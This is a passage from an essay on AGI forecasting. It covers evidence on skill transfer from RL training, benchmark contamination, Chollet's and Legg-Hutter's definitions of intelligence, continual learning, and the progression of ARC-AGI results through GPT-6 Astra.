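| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
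| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

On average, training in the other three fields improved maths 82 percent as much as maths training did. The figure was 50 percent for science, 12 percent for puzzles and 11 percent for logic. These results fit neither the view that intelligence is a single ability, which predicts larger gains in logic and puzzles, nor the view that skills are fully separate, which predicts no gain in maths from training in other fields.

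Training on other skills does not always improve a model's maths. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that maths training improved performance in every other field tested, but training in those fields left maths performance unchanged or worse. Training on database queries lowered maths scores by 4 points.

### Teaching a skill or unlocking it

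Cheng et al. and Yang et al. explain the uneven results the same way. Maths, code and science are common in the text these models first learned from, so later training of almost any kind may help a model use what it already knows. Knights-and-knaves puzzles, which ask who is lying, are rarer, so a model has to learn them during the later training.

Cheng and colleagues tested this by allowing many attempts at each problem. With 64 attempts per problem on a maths contest, their smaller model solved as many problems before training as after. Training had mostly made it more reliable at problems it could already solve. On a logic puzzle, the trained models solved problems that the originals did not. The larger model also did better on the maths contest after training, even with many attempts.

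Some of the unlocking may be recall of memorised problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a maths version of Qwen2.5 the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, a popular test. It completed the rest word for word 55 percent of the time, but never did so on a newer test. Rewarding this model at random still raised its MATH-500 score, whereas only correct rewards steadily improved its performance on freshly generated arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues used models from the same family and included MATH-500 among their tests, so some of the apparent transfer to maths in their results may be better recall of memorised problems.

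Some of the improvement probably also comes from learning the answer format. Yang and colleagues' model began at about 10 percent on a science test where random guessing among four options would score 25 percent. After maths training it reached 20 percent, which is still below guessing, so the 9-point gain is poor evidence that it learned any science from the maths.

These results favour the skill-bundle view for abilities that a model did not pick up in its initial training. They provide much less evidence about the initial training itself, which many people who hold the single-factor view think is the source of general ability. To test that, researchers would have to train models from scratch with and without legal text, for example, and compare how well they answer chemistry questions.

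### Habits that carry over

Training on one skill can also improve another when both require a similar way of working. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a Qwen model on 363 office tasks, such as reconciling spreadsheets and scheduling, none of which involved software engineering. Its score on held-out office tasks rose from 10.0 to 27.5 percent. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, which asks a model to fix problems in real software, rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent, about a third of the gain on office tasks. A companion paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), also reports a gain of 2.8 points on a test of command-line work.

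The trained model ran formal tests of its code in 73 percent of attempts, up from 38 percent before training, and added about a quarter as many lines. Ritchie and colleagues argue that it had learned to keep track of its goals and check its work. Someone who thinks of intelligence as a list of separate skills can add checking one's work to the list. But because that skill improves both bookkeeping and programming, there are fewer separate skills than the list suggests.

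The gain was uneven even within software. The trained model solved 77 problems that the original had failed but, judging by the overall scores, failed about 35 that the original had solved. There was only one training run, and it began with examples from a stronger model, so some of the improvement may come from imitation. Ritchie and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data and benefits if customers believe its data improves skills beyond the one it covers.

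*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a small Qwen model on 100 text-based games raised its score on a separate set of reasoning problems from 56.0 to 63.5 percent. The same procedure raised the score to 62.3 percent with 100 maths problems and to 59.0 percent with 100 programming problems. The lead of games over maths is small, and its margin of error does not cover differences between training runs. Still, it is striking that games helped about as much as maths, since most of the test problems were not games. Changes on harder maths contests and real software tasks were inconclusive.

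A training task's resemblance to the target task is apparently a poor guide to how well the training will transfer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared models for simulated science experiments better than training on a more realistic household simulation did. The paper suggests choosing training tasks that require a lot of planning and give the model a lot of information.

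### Why it is hard to know what a model has not seen

A transfer test needs a held-out task, meaning one the model has not practised in any form. Outsiders usually cannot check whether a model has practised a task. For example, if a company trains its new model heavily on code and the model also improves at law, people might credit transfer when the company had also bought legal training data.

The difficulty remains even when developers publish the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that pose the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one such item for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76 percent of the problems from a programming contest site. No standard filter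 caught more than 6.5 percent of the matches, because these filters mainly look for shared wording.

Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by the same amount on the half it had not seen. A higher score on unseen questions from the same test can therefore look like general improvement. Olmo 3 did not improve on a related test of detective stories, which fits the skill-bundle view. But its accuracy on those stories was close to chance, so they may have been too hard to reveal a modest gain.

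One remedy is to use tests that did not exist when the training data was collected. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, also from Surge AI, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a large Chinese model on 1,700 programming tasks and tested it on six programming benchmarks, four of which came out after Surge had collected the tasks. Scores rose on all six. On a test of adding features to software, the score rose from 31.0 to 43.4 percent, and on projects that take many hours, the model went from completing 1 of 20 to 5 of 20. This is good evidence that the training did more than teach the tests, but all six tests were about programming, so the results do not show how far the benefit extends to other skills.

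Epoch AI proposes testing whether models' general scores predict their results on an unusual task. This test could cover more than one field and needs no access to the training process. The benchmark would have to stay private so that developers could not train for it. Epoch AI also suspects that tests on which the best models do badly attract the most attention, so anyone who relied on well-known tests would overestimate how often models fail. Researchers would therefore have to choose the unusual tasks before anyone knew how models did on them.

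### What developers' purchases show

Epoch AI counts developers' purchases of practice environments for single industries as evidence for the contingent world, but these purchases could also occur if training transferred broadly between skills. Suppose an insurance environment raises a model's score on insurance work by 10 points and on all other office work by 2. Insurers may pay enough for the 10-point gain to justify the purchase, even though the 2-point gain across all other office work is worth more in total. Given Ritchie and colleagues' results, a developer might even buy the environment mainly for the 2-point gain. The purchases rule out only transfer so complete that specialised practice adds nothing, which few people expect.

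A more useful figure would be how much practice a model needs for each additional industry. The fiftieth industry should require far less than the first if transfer is strong, and about as much if skills are separate. Developers could work this out from their own records, but not from their total spending, which might rise simply because a company is entering more industries.

### What partial transfer does to the date

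Even weak transfer can bring AGI much closer if it reaches many fields. Suppose that a model falls short in 100 fields by 10 points each, and that developers can train 50 points' worth of improvement a year. With no transfer they need 1,000 points, which takes 20 years. Now suppose that each point gained in one field adds 0.05 points in each of the other 99. Every trained point is then worth

1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 points

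and the wait falls to 3.4 years.

But the experiments suggest that some fields gain little from training in other fields. If 20 of the 100 fields neither give nor receive any transfer, the other 80 take 3.2 years and those 20 take another 4, which is more than half of the 7.2-year total. A forecaster who measured transfer only in the other 80 would expect AGI about four years too early.

The calculation may overstate transfer because it assumes that benefits from different fields add up. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on maths, science and logic together, it scored 80 percent in maths, slightly below the 83 percent it reached with maths alone. If several kinds of training all unlock the same knowledge, the second and third contribute little. But Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on all six fields at once generally matched models trained on each field alone, which suggests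 that developers can cover many fields without giving up much performance in any of them.

Work without a checkable answer may be among the fields where AI improves more slowly. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on chat requests, with rewards from a model that scores the quality of answers, improved models' maths skills nearly as much as training on maths did. Training with automatic answer-checking transferred less to open-ended work, and the benefit levelled off. Developers can still train open-ended skills directly, but they cannot count on training in maths and code to produce them.

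Forecasters' timelines can differ by decades because they disagree about how far progress in one skill spreads to others. In an Epoch AI podcast from about 2025, Ege Erdil put sustained economic growth above 5 percent a year about 35 years away, while his colleague Matthew Barnett said 10 to 15. Erdil gave little weight to rapid gains in maths because he saw much slower progress in carrying out and adapting plans. He cited Claude, which knew the walkthroughs for a Pokémon game but took some 72 hours to get out of one of its caves. The growth in METR's time horizons since then is evidence against his pessimism about long tasks, although most of the tasks METR uses are in software, where developers have trained their models hardest.

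## What does it mean to define intelligence as efficient learning?

Someone who holds the learning-efficiency view would ask how much training on software produced the growth in METR's time horizons before calling it progress in intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, developed this view in detail in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argues that developers can "buy" skill at almost any task, so a high score alone is weak evidence of intelligence.

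### How developers buy skill

One way to make a system skilled at a task is to build knowledge of the task into it. IBM did this with Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but was useless for anything except similar board games.

The other way is to supply more training data. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores situations from a video game, each with a good response. Given a new situation, it returns the response stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, but no amount of data would help it with anything unlike what it had stored.

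He thought the deep learning systems of 2019 resembled this table. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Mitchell's point about the bar exam also applies to chess. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other things, but a program can play well without having those abilities.

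### Local, broad and extreme generalization

Generalization is the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible game doesn't generalize at all, because its search covers every situation that can arise. Chollet distinguishes three degrees of generalization above zero.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
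|---|---|---|
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a range of related tasks | Making coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People |

He matches these degrees to the hierarchy of human abilities, with local generalization at the level of single skills and extreme generalization at the level of g. In 2019 he thought even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached broad generalization.

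It also matters whether we count the developers' experience as well as the system's. Suppose an engineer studies a type of IQ puzzle and writes a program that solves it. The test puzzles may be new to the program, but the engineer has already worked out how to solve puzzles of that type. Chollet therefore wants test tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, whereas most machine-learning tests only require that the system has not seen them.

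### The formula

Chollet separates an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces, and holds that only the system can be intelligent. In a game-playing AI, the system is the method that builds and trains a neural network, and the skill program is the finished network that plays one game.

He measures knowledge by algorithmic complexity. H(s) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs s, and H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given r. If r contains most of s, then H(s | r) is small.

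For a given task, let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the test, and let R be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. Chollet then defines

priors: P = [H(S) − H(S | system at the start)] ÷ H(S)

experience: E = Σ [H(S | system) − H(S | system, new data)] ÷ H(S)

generalization difficulty: GD = H(S | R, system at the start) ÷ H(S)

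P is the share of the solution that the system has before training. E adds up how much the system could have learned about the solution from the new data at each step of training. GD is the share of the solution that the starting system and R together do not contain.

GD can be high even when R fits the training data perfectly. Suppose a system must label numbers true or false, and has seen −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true. One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero". If the test asks about −0.1 and the right answer is true, this rule fails. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

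The intelligence of the system is then

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Here θ is the skill the task requires, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. C is a curriculum, one possible course of training that gets the system to that skill, and p(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such curricula, so a system that often fails to reach the required skill scores lower. The average runs over the scope, the set of tasks being considered. A system therefore scores high if it starts with little relevant knowledge and, with little relevant experience, reaches valued skills on tasks where the test differs a good deal from the training.

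### Three systems learn a game

Suppose three systems reach the same score on a new game. Fast needs 50 rounds, Medium needs 100, and Slow needs a million. Assume the solution is 1,000 bits long, none of it is built into the systems, and each round contains 20 bits of information about it.

Fast takes in all 20 bits every round, so its experience is 50 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 1. Slow takes in only a thousandth of a bit per round, so nearly everything in a round is still new to it the next time. The formula therefore counts about 20 bits for each of the million rounds, and Slow's experience is about 20,000. All three systems have the same required skill and value, so we can compare them by GD ÷ (P + E).

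| System | Rounds | P | E | GD | GD ÷ (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 100 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fast, given the rules | 50 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slow | 1,000,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 0.5 | 0.000025 |
| Fast, given a winning strategy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary leaderboard would show a tie in every case. On Chollet's measure Fast is first, but if it had started with the rules and still needed 50 rounds to learn the rest, it would fall behind Medium. Having the rules leaves P + E at 1 in this example, but it lowers the score by reducing GD, because the system has less to work out for itself. To fall behind Slow as well, Fast would have to start with almost the whole winning strategy.

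The formula ignores computing power. Fast could run a data centre for a week between rounds and keep the same score. Chollet mentions efficiency in computation, time and energy as alternatives, but in 2019 he thought efficiency in using information was the most useful for research.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had taken a different approach in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and measure it by

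Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any situation that a computer could simulate and that gives a total reward of at most 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity, which Chollet writes as H. The sum runs over every such environment.

Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so one that takes 30 more bits to describe counts about a billionth as much. They do this to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, and a basic program that tracks which actions have led to reward scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score.

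Slow learning lowers an agent's score on this measure. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1/2 for the right action in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. An agent that finds the right action in time for round 4 scores 1/8 in total, while one that finds it in time for round 11 scores about 1/1,000. But an agent with the right action built in scores the full 1, with no penalty for the built-in knowledge, whereas Chollet would give that agent no credit.

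Legg and Hutter also reject computing efficiency as part of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

A forecaster could hardly use Legg and Hutter's scale, since they admit that nobody knows where people would fall on it. The scale also depends on Kolmogorov complexity (K), which cannot be computed, though Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the measure's wide range of environments but rejects its appeal to Occam's razor.

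### Learning on the job

Recent arguments about timelines often concern a practical version of the learning-efficiency view, namely whether a model can keep learning after its release, as an employee does on the job. Researchers call this continual learning.

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called language models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get them to do simple jobs for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts, and rated their work five out of ten. A new human editor might start no better, but would notice what went wrong and improve. Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. He argues that no student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

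Patel therefore disagreed with Anthropic's Trenton Bricken, who thought developers could automate white-collar work within five years just by collecting data on every task, even if AI progress otherwise stalled. Patel thought that without further progress, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

Patel gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person by 2032. Requiring a system to learn on the job delayed his date by four years. An *AI 2027* co-author replied that he roughly agreed about the taxes but expected human-like learning by the end of 2028, because he thought AI programmers would speed up research enough to produce the missing methods within the same year. The two agree about what is missing, so their four-year disagreement is mostly about the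 pace of research.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, took a position similar to Patel's in November 2025. He told Patel in an interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he expected that making models another hundred times larger would help but would not transform what they could do.

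Sutskever also questioned the usual target, remarking that a human being is not an AGI because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead (reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). He imagined a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows very little and is eager to learn. A developer aiming for such a system could release it before it can do most jobs, provided it could learn them.

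Two people at Anthropic were more optimistic. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning was probably "not as difficult as it seems", and Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports.

Developers buy practice environments to teach models particular software. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. He expected early versions of continual learning in 2026 but still thought the human level might take another five to ten years. His argument seems to overlook the possibility that practice in many different environments might itself make a model a faster learner.

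### Learning within the context window

Models already learn a little during use. When Patel writes an essay with a model, its first few suggestions are bad, but they improve after he rewrites a paragraph and shows the model his version. This learning exists only in the context window, so it is lost when the session ends.

This counts as learning on Chollet's definition, which allows a system to store what it has learned in any form. But a context window has limited room. Some software carries forward a running summary of the session, but Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. He expects summaries to work even worse outside programming, where less of what people learn is easy to write down.

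In a reply to Patel, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought better continual learning might well grow out of learning in context. He also disputed Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is fundamentally unlike human learning. People mostly learn a job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and Greenblatt thought models could do the same. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. If he is right, steady improvement could close the gap. Patel saw no obvious way to fit continual learning into current models, which would make the date of AGI depend on an invention.

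### Slow learners that can be copied

A person's skill is lost when she dies, but developers can copy a trained model as often as they like. Greenblatt expects developers to make up for slow learning partly through this "learn once deploy many" strategy.

In the game example, Slow needs 20,000 times as many rounds as Fast. If 100,000 workplaces need the skill and each has to train its own copy of Fast, they use 5 million rounds in total. The developer can instead train one copy of Slow in a million rounds and distribute it to all of them. With more than 20,000 workplaces, Slow needs less total practice than Fast. Slow may then be just as useful to an employer, even though it scores very low on Chollet's formula.

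But copying doesn't help with knowledge specific to one office, or with work that changes before a million rounds are complete. Greenblatt still expects AI to fully automate AI research before it matches the best human learners, so under his forecast, the learning gap would not necessarily delay the largest effects of AI.

Copying would also make a fast learner far more powerful. Patel points out that copies of a model could do different jobs and pool what they learn, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime of thought takes about 3 × 10^23 operations. He expected training runs to use 10^27, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. An AI that learned as much as a person from the same amount of computation would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. Someone who accepts this could expect ordinary test scores to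 give little warning of it.

### Objections to the definition

Nobody can calculate Chollet's score for a real system, because no general method can find the shortest program that solves a task. Chollet hoped for computable approximations, but conceded that quantifying all of a system's priors is generally impractical. He recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, on the same tasks and at the same level of skill.

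That is hard to arrange for a language model and a person. When a model is given a new task, everything it has learned from the internet counts among its priors. A person has read far less but was born with some knowledge of the world. Chollet relies on a theory from developmental psychology that people start with basic ideas of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry. He designed a set of puzzles called ARC to require only these ideas.

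The score also depends on the scope and the values ω, which the evaluator chooses. Chollet chooses tasks within human experience and accepts that this choice is subjective. This choice favours systems that learn what people learn, and a system would get no credit for being quick at problems no person could attempt. This matters less for AGI timelines, since most definitions of AGI refer to human tasks.

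Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose in *On the Measure of a Model* that we measure generality instead of intelligence, and define generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. They show that models with higher ARC scores do not reliably do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, or on tests of question answering and coding.

Chollet could reply that a model with little ability to learn can still do well on familiar tasks if it has had plenty of training, so the scores need not agree. But he also says that a good test of intelligence should predict success on a range of real-world tasks. The mismatch is therefore a problem for ARC, though less of a problem for the definition it is based on.

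Measuring generality still requires someone to choose the distribution of tasks, and a developer could get a high average by training on all of them. Dhar and colleagues themselves argue that an average is not enough, because two models with the same average can fail on very different tasks. They propose measuring generality as the reciprocal of the spread of a model's successes along a scale of difficulty. By that formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is about 32 times as general as one that solves every task up to difficulty 10. The score therefore means little without knowing how much each model can do.

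### Measuring the remaining gap

On the learning-efficiency view, progress means reaching the same skill on unfamiliar tasks with fewer examples or less built-in help. Higher scores that come from extra training data don't count as progress, nor does a larger store of facts or a longer time horizon on software tasks that resemble those in training.

A forecaster can express the remaining gap between people and AI systems as a ratio. If people need 50 rounds to learn a typical new game and the best AI system needs a million, the system has to become 20,000 times as efficient to match them. That takes about 14 years if the ratio halves every year, and a little over four if it falls tenfold every year. The forecaster would need to track this ratio for years, over many kinds of task, before extending the trend with any confidence.

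Patel had no such record. He chose 2032 partly because GPT-1 had come out only seven years before his estimate, and another seven years seemed long enough for someone to find a method. He also expected the chance of AGI in any given year to drop after 2030, since developers can't keep increasing training computation more than fourfold a year beyond this decade. If nobody has solved continual learning by then, he thinks the world could look relatively normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

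## What happened when AI models passed tests of learning something new?

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to test the learning-efficiency view, and for five years AI models did badly on them. Since late 2024, models have done well on the original puzzles, then on a harder set, and then on a collection of games that come without instructions. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra learned most of those games in fewer moves than a typical successful human player. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI models. The foundation still does not call Astra AGI, and some critics accuse it of moving the goalposts.

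### Three versions of the test

The 2019 puzzles, which ARC Prize now calls ARC-AGI-1, use coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives some typical rules, such as moving objects as if by gravity or removing everything except the largest structure.

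In a puzzle of the second kind, the first pair might start with a large red block and two small blue ones and end with only the red block. The rule could be "keep red" or "keep the largest". If the largest block in the next pair is green and it remains, only "keep the largest" still fits. The next puzzle has a different rule, so the solver has to start again.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It has the same format, but a solver often has to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. ARC-AGI-3, released a year later, consists of turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. One game, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to discover the kind of information that a grid puzzle provides from the start.

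| Test | Typical time for people | How people did |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 30 seconds a puzzle | Two testers scored 97 and 98 percent |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5 minutes a puzzle | At least two people solved each puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 8 minutes for a completed game | At least two of ten people completed each game |

These figures come from Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, and from the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the games. ARC Prize often says that humans score 100 percent, meaning that people can solve every item, though not every person solves them all. OpenAI (2026), in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, used ARC Prize's records to estimate that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games. A model that scores 50 percent on those games may therefore do as well as an ordinary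 person.

### How models came to solve the grid puzzles

The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models brought little improvement. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, even the language models of March 2026 do poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they have to answer without first reasoning or adapting to the puzzle.

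Results improved once systems could do that. The breakthrough in the 2024 contest was test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters using the puzzle's own examples. The top score was 53.5 percent. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with far more computation. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) puts the cost at roughly $2,000 a task.

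Years of more training on text barely changed these scores, which is evidence against the view that such training is enough to raise general ability. It is weaker evidence against the single-factor view as a whole, because reasoning could be another way to raise the same ability.

Scores fell again with ARC-AGI-2. Several models scored between 0 and 1.3 percent at its launch, according to eWeek, and the best model had reached about 3 percent by May 2025. In July, Elon Musk's company xAI scored 16 percent, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches v3 interactive benchmark and 10K agent contest* (2025). Late that year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 percent, or 54 percent with a harness from the company Poetiq that had the model refine its answers. The harness raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 a task. By July 2026, sixteen months after the test's launch, the best score was above 90 percent.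 Models had taken about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1.

### Had the models practised?

In their technical report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and his colleagues argue that AI reasoning depends on knowledge coverage, meaning how much a model has already learned about the field a problem comes from. They did not conclude that models had become good at learning in general. They think AI can reliably automate a task if the training data covers the field well and there is a way to check the answers.

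Their evidence includes an example from Gemini 3's reasoning. ARC Prize gives models the grids as numbers and does not mention colours or the name of the test. Gemini 3 nevertheless wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC data.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the model had memorised any answers, because the test puzzles are private. But a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, keep the correct solutions and train on the reasoning. If the model practised on millions of these, most test puzzles would resemble one it had already practised. Chollet and colleagues think the models had overfitted to the puzzles in some way like this, perhaps by accident, but admit that they cannot say how much it raised scores.

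Cognizant trained a network with 75 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a large language model's, on ARC data alone. In about four hours on one chip, it learned to solve roughly 76 percent of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only about 17 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. This supports Chollet's old point that developers can train a system to be skilled at almost any task, including ARC, which he designed to prevent this.

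CompressARC, another small system, by Liao and Gu, starts from random parameters and trains for about 20 minutes on only the puzzle it is trying to solve. It still solves 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. So some of these puzzles can be solved without prior practice, though no system with so little experience has come close to the best scores.

Chollet and colleagues say that people's ability to reason, unlike AI's, is not bound to knowledge in this way. That seems too strong, since most people would reason badly about a tax dispute without knowing any tax law. The contrast is more convincing for simple puzzles, where people need almost no specialised knowledge.

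### How the games measure learning

ARC Prize tried to make the games harder to practise for. Only 25 of the 135 are public, and the private ones are deliberately different from those. Its designers also checked whether one program could solve two games and be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If so, the games probably had too much in common.

Each game has several levels, and the first is a simple introduction. For each level, the score compares the number of actions the AI took, a, with a human baseline, h:

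level score = (h ÷ a)²

ARC Prize squares the ratio of the baseline's actions to the AI's, so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. The squaring is meant to penalise trial and error, which had done well in a 2025 preview contest, where the top two entries mostly searched through as many actions as they could.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An AI that finishes only the first three levels, using twice the baseline number of actions on each, would score

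(1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 × 25 percent = 10 percent

At the March 2026 release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent on the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. A model could earn that score by finishing only the first level of about four games as efficiently as people do.

The squared score can also make a fairly good player look poor. An AI that finished every level with 26 percent more actions than the baseline would score 63 percent.

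The baseline changed soon after the launch. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline was the performance of the second-best of ten players. By the April version of the paper, it was roughly the median among players who completed the level. This baseline is lower but still above the average person's performance, because it excludes everyone who got stuck.

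### What a model may remember

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent, which OpenAI found puzzling because the model had finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI blamed the low score on the harness, the software that connected the model to the test.

ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action but kept a record of its moves and the brief notes in its replies. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness began deleting the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the private reasoning between actions. The other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of deleting its beginning. On the public games, these settings raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the amount of text it generated to about a sixth.

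The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's score of 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent. But Sol's score came from the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for Opus 5's.

ARC Prize had a good reason to be strict about harnesses, because it had tried one that researchers at Duke University built with a few public games in mind. On a variant of one game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent, but on another the score stayed at 0. The researchers had in effect supplied a strategy that did not carry over.

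OpenAI's settings contain nothing about the games. In a reply that The Decoder added to its article, Chollet allowed general settings that every customer can use, provided the tester reports the settings and the cost, but ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark. This rule seems sensible for comparing AI with people, who remember their own reasoning from one move to the next.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

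ARC Prize therefore ran Astra both ways and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's two settings, so it also preserves Astra's private reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read. Astra can run at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much reasoning it does before each reply.

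| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI advertised the 99.9 percent, and many outlets set it beside Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two models used different harnesses. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still an enormous improvement for models released a few months apart.

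With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort makes little difference. When effort is set to "none", there is presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain in that row probably comes from a better record of the game. With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because it then did more of its thinking in its replies, which the harness keeps.

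Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as closed to rival developers, but according to TNW, the adapter's features are documented and any developer can call them. ARC Prize will keep publishing both scores. It wants a common setup for comparing models and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes.

### Fewer moves than people

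At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and it used 51.7 percent fewer actions on average. It worked out the rules of each game and recorded them in its own shorthand, such as "rotate=(49,18)" for the cell that turns part of a mechanism.

Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that action efficiency would still separate people from AI. It thought that even an AI that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. That expectation was wrong for games of this kind. A forecaster who measures the remaining gap by how much more experience AI needs than people would now have to say that it has closed on these games.

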